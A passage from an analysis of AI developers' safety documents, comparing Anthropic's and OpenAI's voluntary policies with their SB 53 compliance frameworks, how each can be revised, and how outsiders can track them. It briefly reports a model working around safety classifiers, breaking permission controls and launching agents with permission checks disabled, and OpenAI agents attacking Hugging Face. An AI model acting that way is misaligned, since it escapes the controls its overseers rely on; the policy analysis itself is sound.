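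If OpenAI released the same model in the same way today, a claim that it had breached its framework would be much harder to win. The FGF does not require misalignment safeguards just because a model reaches a high cyber tier. It covers deception under loss of control, where Tier 2 requires both expert-level performance on long tasks and a reliable ability to evade detection. A model without long-range autonomy would probably not reach that tier. The FGF thus makes autonomy part of the test, much as OpenAI claimed the PF did, so the dispute over the phrase "in conjunction with" would largely disappear.

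The Attorney General would need to find a breach of the FGF's own terms, such as a skipped evaluation. Leaving out a safeguard that only the PF required would not in itself violate the FGF.

The arguments for making the PF binding would not help much either. OpenAI has now designated another document, which weakens the argument from the statutory definition. The FGF's reference to Appendix B concerns how OpenAI governs deployment, while the dispute was about which safeguards the model needed. The PF would still be useful evidence of what OpenAI considers an acceptable risk.

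The claim about misleading statements would hardly change. OpenAI's statement that it follows the PF would no longer count as a statement about compliance with its legal framework, so the second ban would not cover it. The first ban would still cover it if it concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Statements about misalignment safeguards meet that condition more easily than statements about safeguards against criminals, because the definition generally excludes cyberattacks that people direct at every step. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had activated the PF's safeguards against a misaligned model, it could be liable under SB 53 even though the PF is voluntary.

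## How each document can be changed

A developer can weaken either its compliance framework or its voluntary policy without a regulator's permission. The main legal difference is that SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its compliance framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it changes a voluntary policy, the developer is bound only by its own promises about approval and publicity. Anthropic's promises about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) are stricter than the statute, but Anthropic can change those promises too.

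### What "freely revisable" means

Developers can change both kinds of document without outside approval, and no rule stops them from weakening the text. For example, OpenAI could delete the deployment rule from its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) and write only that it "considers" remaining risk. Releasing a model with unacceptable risk would then no longer be a breach in itself.

SB 53 does limit changes to a compliance framework in other ways. The framework must still cover all ten required subjects, so OpenAI could weaken its passage on the security of model weights but not delete it. A revision also doesn't excuse an earlier breach. If OpenAI skipped a promised evaluation in June and deleted the promise in July, it would still have violated the Act.

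The Act requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The review can end without any change, and the developer does not have to publish what it found.

The 30-day rule does not require advance notice. Suppose a company deletes a promised test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without running the test on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The rule by itself seems to allow this, although the public would rely on an outdated text for four weeks. California's Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the published version until the new one was published, or that the old text misled readers. The Act does not settle whether the company would be in violation.

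The law does not set a standard for justifying a change. A company could write that it dropped a test because the test had become too expensive or because its competitors did not run it. That explanation would be legally sufficient on its face, as long as it was not materially false or misleading.

### What "material" leaves open

SB 53 does not define a material modification, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. If it wrongly judges a change immaterial and does not publish the new text, it risks a penalty for failing to publish a required document.

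To decide whether a change is material, a court could borrow a test from American securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Here, the equivalent of the investor might be someone concerned about catastrophic risk. Under a narrower test, a change would be material only if it altered what the developer had to do. No court is known to have chosen between these tests.

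Anthropic's edits to the RSP show how hard it can be to judge whether a change must be published, although SB 53's rule on modifications does not apply to the RSP if the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) is Anthropic's only legal framework. In the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory" but also acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated AI research. A company that relied on the first description might decide that it had nothing to publish.

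Smaller edits can matter too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. Version 3.4 promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback but omits the word "separate". Readers could see the omission as a stylistic edit or as the loss of an independent check.

The Act also doesn't specify whether several small changes can add up to a material one. If a company shortened a test by 10% five times, the test would end up 41% shorter, though each cut might have seemed immaterial.

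### Approval and notice

Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. SB 53 does not specify who must approve a change and allows publication up to 30 days after it takes effect.

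Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) depend more on management. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI promises to review the PF at least once a year.

These approval rules are voluntary. If Anthropic's chief executive changed the RSP without asking the board, he would break the company's policy, but that alone would not break SB 53's rules on modifications.

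SB 53 requires OpenAI and Anthropic to follow the procedures in their own compliance frameworks, such as OpenAI's yearly assessment of the FGF and Anthropic's changelog for the FCF. Either company could amend its procedures, but it would have to follow the existing ones until it did.

The EU Code of Practice is stricter about notice. A signatory must record every update in a changelog, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. It therefore cannot leave out a change by calling it immaterial. It must also give the EU AI Office the updated framework within five business days. The signatory must assess the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the framework. A serious incident could be such a reason.

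However, most of this information goes to the AI Office. If OpenAI changed a passage of its full EU framework that does not appear in the FGF, the AI Office would learn of the change within days, but the public might never do so.

### The removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Without them, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

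Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the automated-research threshold:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
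- **Competitors have strong protections.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

If even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, neither commitment applies. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

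Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. First, tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed its thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but these results were ambiguous, as were those of a long laboratory trial. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently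 not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic could not promise to build such protections because of the last difficulty, but it could have promised to stop training without them despite that difficulty, since a company can decline to train a model it cannot secure. The case for removing the commitment therefore depends mostly on the argument about competitors, which is plausible but hard to test.

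In their analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the added transparency but objected that Anthropic judges its own progress. The new commitments to delay have a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors' safety arguments are strong.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. In a follow-up post, he pointed out that Anthropic "can change the contents at any time", so the new policy depends mainly on trust.

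Since version 3.1, the RSP has stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause outside the listed situations, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

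In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's voluntary actions "first steps" that he hoped to formalize over time. The waiting period is already much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommended. Unless Anthropic writes the waiting period into the RSP or the FCF, the company can shorten it further without following the RSP's approval procedure or giving notice under SB 53.

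### If the RSP had been the legal framework

If Anthropic had designated the RSP as its framework under SB 53 on 1 January 2026, removing the commitment to pause would surely have been a material modification. Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish version 3.0 and a justification, but the Act would not have stopped it from removing the commitment.

Anthropic voluntarily published more than this, and sooner. On 24 February it released the full policy and a post explaining its reasons, with links to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and first Risk Report. SB 53 would not have required the roadmap or the report to accompany a modified framework.

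Anthropic could have been clearer about what it had removed. The announcement does not mention pausing, and describes the new policy as adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". The changelog calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. The policy's introduction does explain that the previous RSP committed Anthropic to reducing risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, and that this has changed. Someone who read only the changelog and the announcement could have missed this revision, which was the most important one. SB 53 might not have helped, because it requires a justification for changes but not a list of them.

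Legal status would have made more difference before and after the revision. Until 24 February, training a model capable of catastrophic harm without the promised safeguards would have violated state law. After that, the new commitments to delay would have been binding, although the Attorney General would have had to prove what Anthropic knew about its lead. Version 3.0 would also have had to cover all ten statutory subjects, which Anthropic did not design it to do.

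In December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Just over two months later, it abandoned one that many press reports treated as its core safety promise. It did so openly, but SB 53's rule on modifications did not require this, because Anthropic had designated a separate document, the FCF, as its framework under the law. Anthropic's argument holds for material changes to a compliance framework, except that a developer could wait up to 30 days before disclosing them. It does not apply to promises made in a separate voluntary policy.

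### RSP versions 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic issued four versions of the RSP between September 2023 and May 2025. It then issued five in less than five months.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Replaced the commitment to pause; separated company plans from industry recommendations; introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap; removed some risk categories |
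| 3.1 | 2 April | Reworded the automated-research threshold; changed the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports; stated that Anthropic may pause outside the listed situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules on analysing individual models between Risk Reports |
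| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the automated-research threshold; guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; let a report describe the position up to 30 days before publication; required disclosure of redactions; let outside reviewers divide a report between them |

Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight, but version 3.4 reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see everything in a Risk Report. Anthropic said it made this change because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

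The new weapons threshold is harder to classify. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists the team would otherwise need. A model that significantly helped make a far more destructive weapon but could not replace those specialists might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

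The automated-research threshold changed most often. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By version 3.4, the threshold had become two alternative tests, and Anthropic could meet the second on the basis of progress that it expected but that had not yet happened.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's expected progress and the system card concerns a single model.

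METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Version 3.4 had taken effect a week before that date. Anthropic gave a substantive reason for changing the wording, and the timing does not show that it did so to avoid the threshold. But a clarification can determine whether a duty applies to models a company already has. For example, crossing this threshold can trigger an outside review of a Risk Report.

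Version 3.4 is the latest that Anthropic is known to have issued. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering another update in November, intended to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. It is unclear whether Anthropic has issued that update.

Anthropic can also change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without issuing a new RSP. In October it removed the goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards, because it had met the goal almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old text. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it.

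### Changes to the FCF

Anthropic probably changed the FCF during the same period, but the evidence is indirect. Harmful manipulation later appeared among the FCF's listed risks, and Anthropic moved security-audit commitments there from the RSP. Neither fact proves a revision, because the announcement may have been incomplete and the original FCF may already have contained the audit commitments.

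If Anthropic added a whole category of risk, the change was probably material. SB 53 would then have required it to publish the new text and a justification, and the FCF would have required a changelog entry.

The FCF does not seem to fully preserve the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode as saying that the FCF contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, SB 53's requirement that Anthropic comply with the FCF would not stop the company from using a dangerous model internally.

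### Changes to OpenAI's documents

OpenAI published the first version of the PF in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In the second, it stopped tracking persuasion, dropped the lower capability levels and added the exception for competitors' releases. SB 53 was not yet law. If the FGF is OpenAI's only legal framework, SB 53 would not require notice of similar changes to the PF today.

The FGF dates from 28 May 2026, less than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since revised the FGF, the PF or both. Its spokesperson said in November that it had strengthened its safeguards, but OpenAI could do this without changing either document. For instance, OpenAI already promises monitoring in the FGF, so it could add more without a revision.

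If OpenAI adds a new rule about containing its agents to the FGF, the addition would probably be a material modification, so OpenAI would have to publish and justify it within 30 days and then comply with it. OpenAI could instead put the rule only in the PF and later remove it without giving notice under SB 53.

OpenAI must assess the FGF by 1 January 2027 but does not have to publish the assessment. The attack may also have required OpenAI to assess its unpublished EU framework earlier.

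## How outsiders can follow both documents

Outsiders can notice most changes to a developer's two safety documents if someone keeps dated copies of both. Checking whether the developer did what it promised is much harder, because the developer produces most of the public evidence and SB 53 keeps some other evidence confidential.

### Three tracking tasks

An outsider following both documents has to notice when either text changes, notice when a commitment moves from one document to the other, and check whether the developer did what it said it would do.

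An outsider needs two complete copies of the text from different dates to notice a change. Summaries are less reliable. For example, Anthropic's public summaries do not show whether it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Compliance Framework after publication, but dated copies would.

An outsider needs the versions of both documents from before and after a change to see that a commitment has moved from one to the other. Otherwise the commitment can look deleted, as with the security-audit commitments that Anthropic moved from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF).

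Checking what a developer did requires evidence of its conduct, such as test results, incident reports or accounts from employees. How much an outsider can learn depends largely on how the developer worded the commitment. Gallagher describes two cases that the Midas Project investigated:

- **xAI.** In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. Anyone could compare the two numbers, although xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model.
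- **Google.** Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, then that it had conducted additional ones. Outsiders could see the improvement but not the additional evaluations.

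### Public evidence

Changelogs are the easiest place to start. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), much as Anthropic does for the FCF. Edits that OpenAI considers immaterial may not appear in the changelog.

Developers also make commitments in system cards, which can have their own changelogs. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explained that it was restoring the commitment's original wording from an earlier card. The added word narrows the commitment, and someone who tracked only the RSP and the FCF would have missed the change.

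Archived copies can reveal differences that the current text does not show. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misalignment is "low" in a third-party copy of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saved in June 2026, and "very low" in a copy saved from Anthropic's own site in July. The reason is unclear, though the third-party copy may contain an error. The difference matters because Anthropic wrote in September that it now considered this risk low rather than very low, which is an increase from the July copy but no change from the June copy.

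METR's December 2025 survey is useful for checking older wording. It quotes version 2.2 of the RSP and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, often with page numbers, next to the relevant passages of SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Because the survey contains only excerpts, it can't show that a commitment was absent from the full text.

Transparency reports connect a framework to a particular model. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer must publish a report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize:

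- the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps the developer took to fulfil the framework for that model.

A system card can serve as the transparency report. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports under the RSP, its voluntary policy. These reports are mainly evidence of how it follows the RSP, but they may help an outsider check the FCF where both documents cover the same risk.

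Outsiders often can't reproduce the results that developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found this problem with several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools, large computing budgets or model settings unavailable to the public. The analysis notes that such practices are common among frontier developers.

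### Confidential evidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and only staff who need the information may see them. Outsiders therefore can't use the summaries to check whether OpenAI assessed an unreleased model as it promised in the FGF.

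The exemption also covers reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees whom the Act protects as whistleblowers. State officials may pass both kinds of report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Act has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, so they could show that incidents have become more common, but probably not which developer broke its framework.

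Redactions also make the documents harder to follow. If OpenAI redacted the test score at which it places a model in a new risk tier, an outsider could read the reason for the redaction but could not tell whether a model had reached that score. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also has redactions, and OpenAI appears not to have published its full EU framework.

Some information about internal use becomes public because a developer chooses to disclose it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broke permission controls during internal use. It also, very rarely, launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

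### Access to Anthropic's compliance framework

In January 2026, a reader complained online that the FCF was hard to download or copy. Anthropic had published it on a trust portal, a website for compliance documents, which seemed to display the pages as images. But the portal loaded a PDF in the background, and a direct link to it soon appeared online.

The difference in access remained in September. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic linked directly to a PDF of the RSP but sent readers to the trust portal for the FCF. It is unclear whether the portal now lets readers download the FCF or copy its text.

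SB 53 does not specify a file format, so page images may satisfy the duty to publish. But they make changes harder to track because software has to convert them to text before comparing two versions.

### A method for tracking commitments

An outsider can follow both documents in four steps:

1. **Archive both texts.** Save complete copies with the date and version number, and repeat this at least monthly. Record a hash of each file as well. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and a different hash shows that the file has changed.
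2. **Record each commitment.** In a spreadsheet, enter the document, section, exact wording and date, along with the models the commitment covers. Avoid paraphrasing, since replacing "may" with "will" would turn an option into a promise.
3. **Compare versions.** When a commitment disappears from one document, search the other before recording it as deleted. If it has moved, compare the old and new wording.
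4. **Match the commitments to the next model's report.** Use the versions in force when the developer released the model. For each commitment, record whether the developer reports fulfilling it, reports departing from it or gives no evidence.

A lack of evidence doesn't prove a breach, because a developer may have run a promised test and left it out of the system card. However, if the card serves as the transparency report, SB 53 requires it to summarize any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the compliance framework.

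### The system card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, when version 3.4 of the RSP was in force. The two are the same model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards, is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic presents the card as fulfilling both documents. It says it tested the model's risk "as outlined in our RSP and Frontier Compliance Framework", but it identifies only the FCF as its compliance framework for California and the EU Code. The card also appears to serve as Anthropic's transparency report for the model under SB 53, because it gives information the law requires in such a report, such as the type of output, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

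The table applies the fourth step to five subjects. It is based on Anthropic's public descriptions of the FCF, so a full check would need the exact wording of the framework.

| Subject | Document | What Anthropic reports | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for chemical and biological risks | RSP thresholds; also an FCF risk category | The model can help a person with basic training make a known weapon but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Reported as done, with some uncertainty about the second judgment |
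| Safeguards against biological misuse | RSP; also covered by the FCF | Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Reported as done |
| Outside evaluation | FCF, section 5 | External evaluators tested versions with and without harmlessness training, and their input informed the launch decision | Reported as done |
| Harmful manipulation | FCF, by inference | A version trained without safeguards scored in the range for Tier 2 | Tested, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive |
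| Cyber offence | FCF; no RSP threshold | The model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any that Anthropic had released | Tested, but the card's summary gives no risk tier |

The result for harmful manipulation shows why the tracker needs both documents. Anthropic does not specify in the card's summary which document contains the Tier 2 threshold. It is almost certainly the FCF, which covers manipulation and uses tiers, because the RSP has no threshold for manipulation. Someone who checked the card only against the RSP would have nothing to compare the result with.

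Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy to distinguish between capable models, and because it used simulated people instead of real ones. These are good reasons to doubt that the model reached Tier 2, but they also cast doubt on whether the test could rule it out. The next step would be to look up what the FCF requires when a result is inconclusive.

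The headings in a system card do not reliably show which document applies. Anthropic uses the heading "Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) evaluations" even when it cites both the RSP and the FCF, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The corresponding sentence in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, cites only the RSP, but the FCF may still have applied to that model.

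Matching a commitment to a card also doesn't show whether the developer's judgment was right. In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the RSP's automated-research threshold. Zvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, and 1.9 is slightly below the doubling that the threshold requires, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. But it makes it harder for Anthropic to be confident that the model didn't.

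### Independent trackers

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the most useful tracker of both kinds of document. According to Gallagher, it records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and it has analysed both the FCF and the RSP. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, so readers should check its conclusions about violations against the original texts.

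METR's trackers mainly cover voluntary policies. Its December 2025 survey includes twelve documents, among them the RSP and the PF but not the FCF, which Anthropic published that month. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also contains voluntary policies, but the March 2025 version predates both companies' compliance frameworks.

Automated services can detect changes sooner if they monitor the right file. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the 7 and 9 September copies of OpenAI's web page announcing the FGF. It found changes only to the layout and related links, and reported that the framework had not changed. But the comparison covered eight sentences on the announcement page, and the framework is in a separate PDF, which OpenAI could have rewritten without changing those sentences.

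Open Terms Archive has recorded the policies of major generative AI providers twice a day since 11 November 2025. Its collection covers 56 documents from 12 services. It is unclear whether these include safety policies or compliance frameworks, so readers would need to check for both before relying on the archive.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. They will probably measure a developer against the framework it publishes under Illinois law. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is likely to be the FCF and the FGF, or later versions of them, rather than the RSP and the PF. This is an inference from the law's general structure, in which the duties to publish a framework and to undergo audits begin on the same day. The audits could also cover the law's own requirements, such as addressing all ten subjects in the framework.

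If this reading is right, an auditor would not normally check whether Anthropic had published a Risk Report on time, because that promise is in the RSP. The RSP has its own yearly third-party check, so Anthropic could undergo two outside reviews against different documents, and passing one would not show that it had passed the other.

Gallagher argues that an audit against the FCF would achieve little because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with. The criticism applies to any weakly worded commitment, such as OpenAI's statement in the FGF that it "may" consult external experts.

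An audit could uncover failures that outsiders cannot see. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether the company encrypts its unreleased model weights, and one with access to its records could check whether it documented why it considered a model's remaining risk acceptable. An outsider could not verify either of these FGF commitments from a system card alone.

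## Arguments for and against keeping two documents

The best argument for keeping two documents is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not match the risks a company worries about most. The best argument against it is that separation lets a company choose which of its promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI gave brief reasons when they announced their compliance frameworks, but neither fully defended keeping two documents, so some arguments for separation have no named advocate.

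### The case for separation

The case depends on three premises:

1. The law defines catastrophic risk differently from the way a company understands its worst risks.
2. A company has to draft cautiously when it can face penalties for breaking a text.
3. A company can set harder goals in a policy that carries no penalties, and can change that policy faster.

If all of these are true, a company that put everything in one document would probably end up with a less ambitious policy.

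Good evidence supports the premise about definitions, since California's definition covers much smaller harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A company therefore needs two terms, but it could define both in one document. Anthropic could use "statutory catastrophic risk" for California's meaning, choose another phrase for threats to civilization, and state which rules apply to which. This would have a real, though mostly editorial, drawback. The policy would lose some focus, because Anthropic wants to reserve it for its highest-priority risks and would have to add subjects such as harmful manipulation.

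The premise about cautious drafting is plausible, but neither company gave it as a reason in its announcement. A lawyer might well change "we will consult outside experts" to "we may consult outside experts" in a document that carries penalties, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) uses "may". However, OpenAI also leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion in the voluntary PF.

Companies evidently hedge expensive promises even when nobody can fine them. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause that Anthropic included in its old RSP before SB 53 existed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

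Anthropic's account of its own incentives is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic argued that its old RSP gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the next threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Legal penalties would presumably strengthen that incentive. If a biology test gave an ambiguous result, a company that could face a lawsuit over missing safeguards would have another reason to treat the result as negative. But this is an inference from one company's description of itself, and it concerns applying a policy more than drafting one.

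Little in California law supports the claim that a voluntary policy can change faster than a compliance framework. SB 53 doesn't require advance approval for changes to a framework, and it allows more time to publish them than Anthropic's own rule for the RSP does. Legal review might slow down changes to a compliance framework, but neither company has published evidence that it does.

The claim about harder goals is more persuasive. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a goal to launch "moonshot" research projects that would achieve unprecedented levels of security. Such research often fails, and a company would be reluctant to promise success in a document that a prosecutor could enforce. It could write "we aim to" in its legal framework, so that the state would have to show that the company had not tried, but a cautious company might still prefer to leave the goal out.

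A voluntary policy isn't necessarily ambitious, however. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the RSP in February 2026, even though it had designated a different document to comply with SB 53. Williams and Freund also list relatively easy commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They still conclude that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. This is a good reason to have somewhere to publish nonbinding goals, but that could be a clearly marked chapter of a single document.

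### The case against separation

One argument against keeping two documents is that a developer may put its most demanding promises in the voluntary policy instead of the legal framework. SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework the developer designates, and the developer decides what to promise in it. Each firm promise there adds legal risk, so the developer has a reason to include few of them.

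Gallagher made part of this argument in criticizing Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) as too easy to comply with. The GovAI researcher who tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's single policy also seems to prefer one document.

Anthropic's September 2025 endorsement of SB 53 adds to the argument. Anthropic warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It described the RSP and similar practices at other companies, then wrote that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard". Three months later, it designated the FCF instead of the RSP. Anthropic may have meant only the general practice of publishing frameworks and system cards, which it still follows. But if competition tempts companies to weaken their promises, SB 53 gives the least protection to those in a voluntary policy.

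The statute supports the first step of this argument. A court might find other ways to hold a company to its voluntary policy, but no court has done so yet. The second step is true only within limits, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects and the EU Code of Practice sets further criteria.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies include as little as possible in their compliance frameworks. These frameworks cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary policies, including cyber offence at Anthropic and harmful manipulation at both companies. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments from the RSP to the FCF, which the law requires it to follow. It would be unlikely to do that if it wanted to minimise its legal duties.

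Most of the extra breadth, however, comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk and from the EU Code. OpenAI promises much less in the FGF where SB 53 leaves the content to the developer, as it does with outside assessment. A broad list of risks is not necessarily demanding either, since OpenAI lists manipulation but defines no tiers for it. Judging from the companies' texts, developers seem to cover what outside rules specify and to be more selective about the rest. The security-audit commitments are the clearest exception.

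Some of the most demanding promises, such as the PF's rule on safeguards during development and the RSP's commitments to delay development, are outside the designated frameworks. But the voluntary document is not always stricter, since only the PF lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

None of this shows that either company separated its documents to avoid liability. Both already had voluntary policies when SB 53 took effect, and writing a second document just to cover the law's requirements would produce much the same pattern.

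### Public credit and legal responsibility

Another objection is that a company can win public credit for one document while being legally accountable for the other. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop "the development or deployment" of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane, 2026).

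OpenAI imposes this requirement on itself, and the FGF contains no equivalent general rule for stopping development. But a reader could easily take "required" to mean required by law, so OpenAI gets credit for a broader promise than the one in its legal framework. Lehane did acknowledge in the same post that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider made a related complaint about OpenAI's August pause in some of its training. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, he argued that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Although his complaint was not about the two documents, it raises the same question of whether a company deserves credit for restraint it can end when it likes.

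The reply to the objection is that explicit labels, which both companies now use, make the legal position clearer. During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could not be sure whether a breach of the PF would also violate state law, whereas today they would at least know which document to check first.

This is a good reply for lawyers and regulators, who read the frameworks, but it is less convincing for the public, who are more likely to see a blog post such as Lehane's, which did not call the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI could fix this by writing "as our voluntary Preparedness Framework requires". The law also limits how much credit a company can safely claim, and the California Attorney General's Office is already suing OpenAI over its safety assurances.

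### Possible remedies

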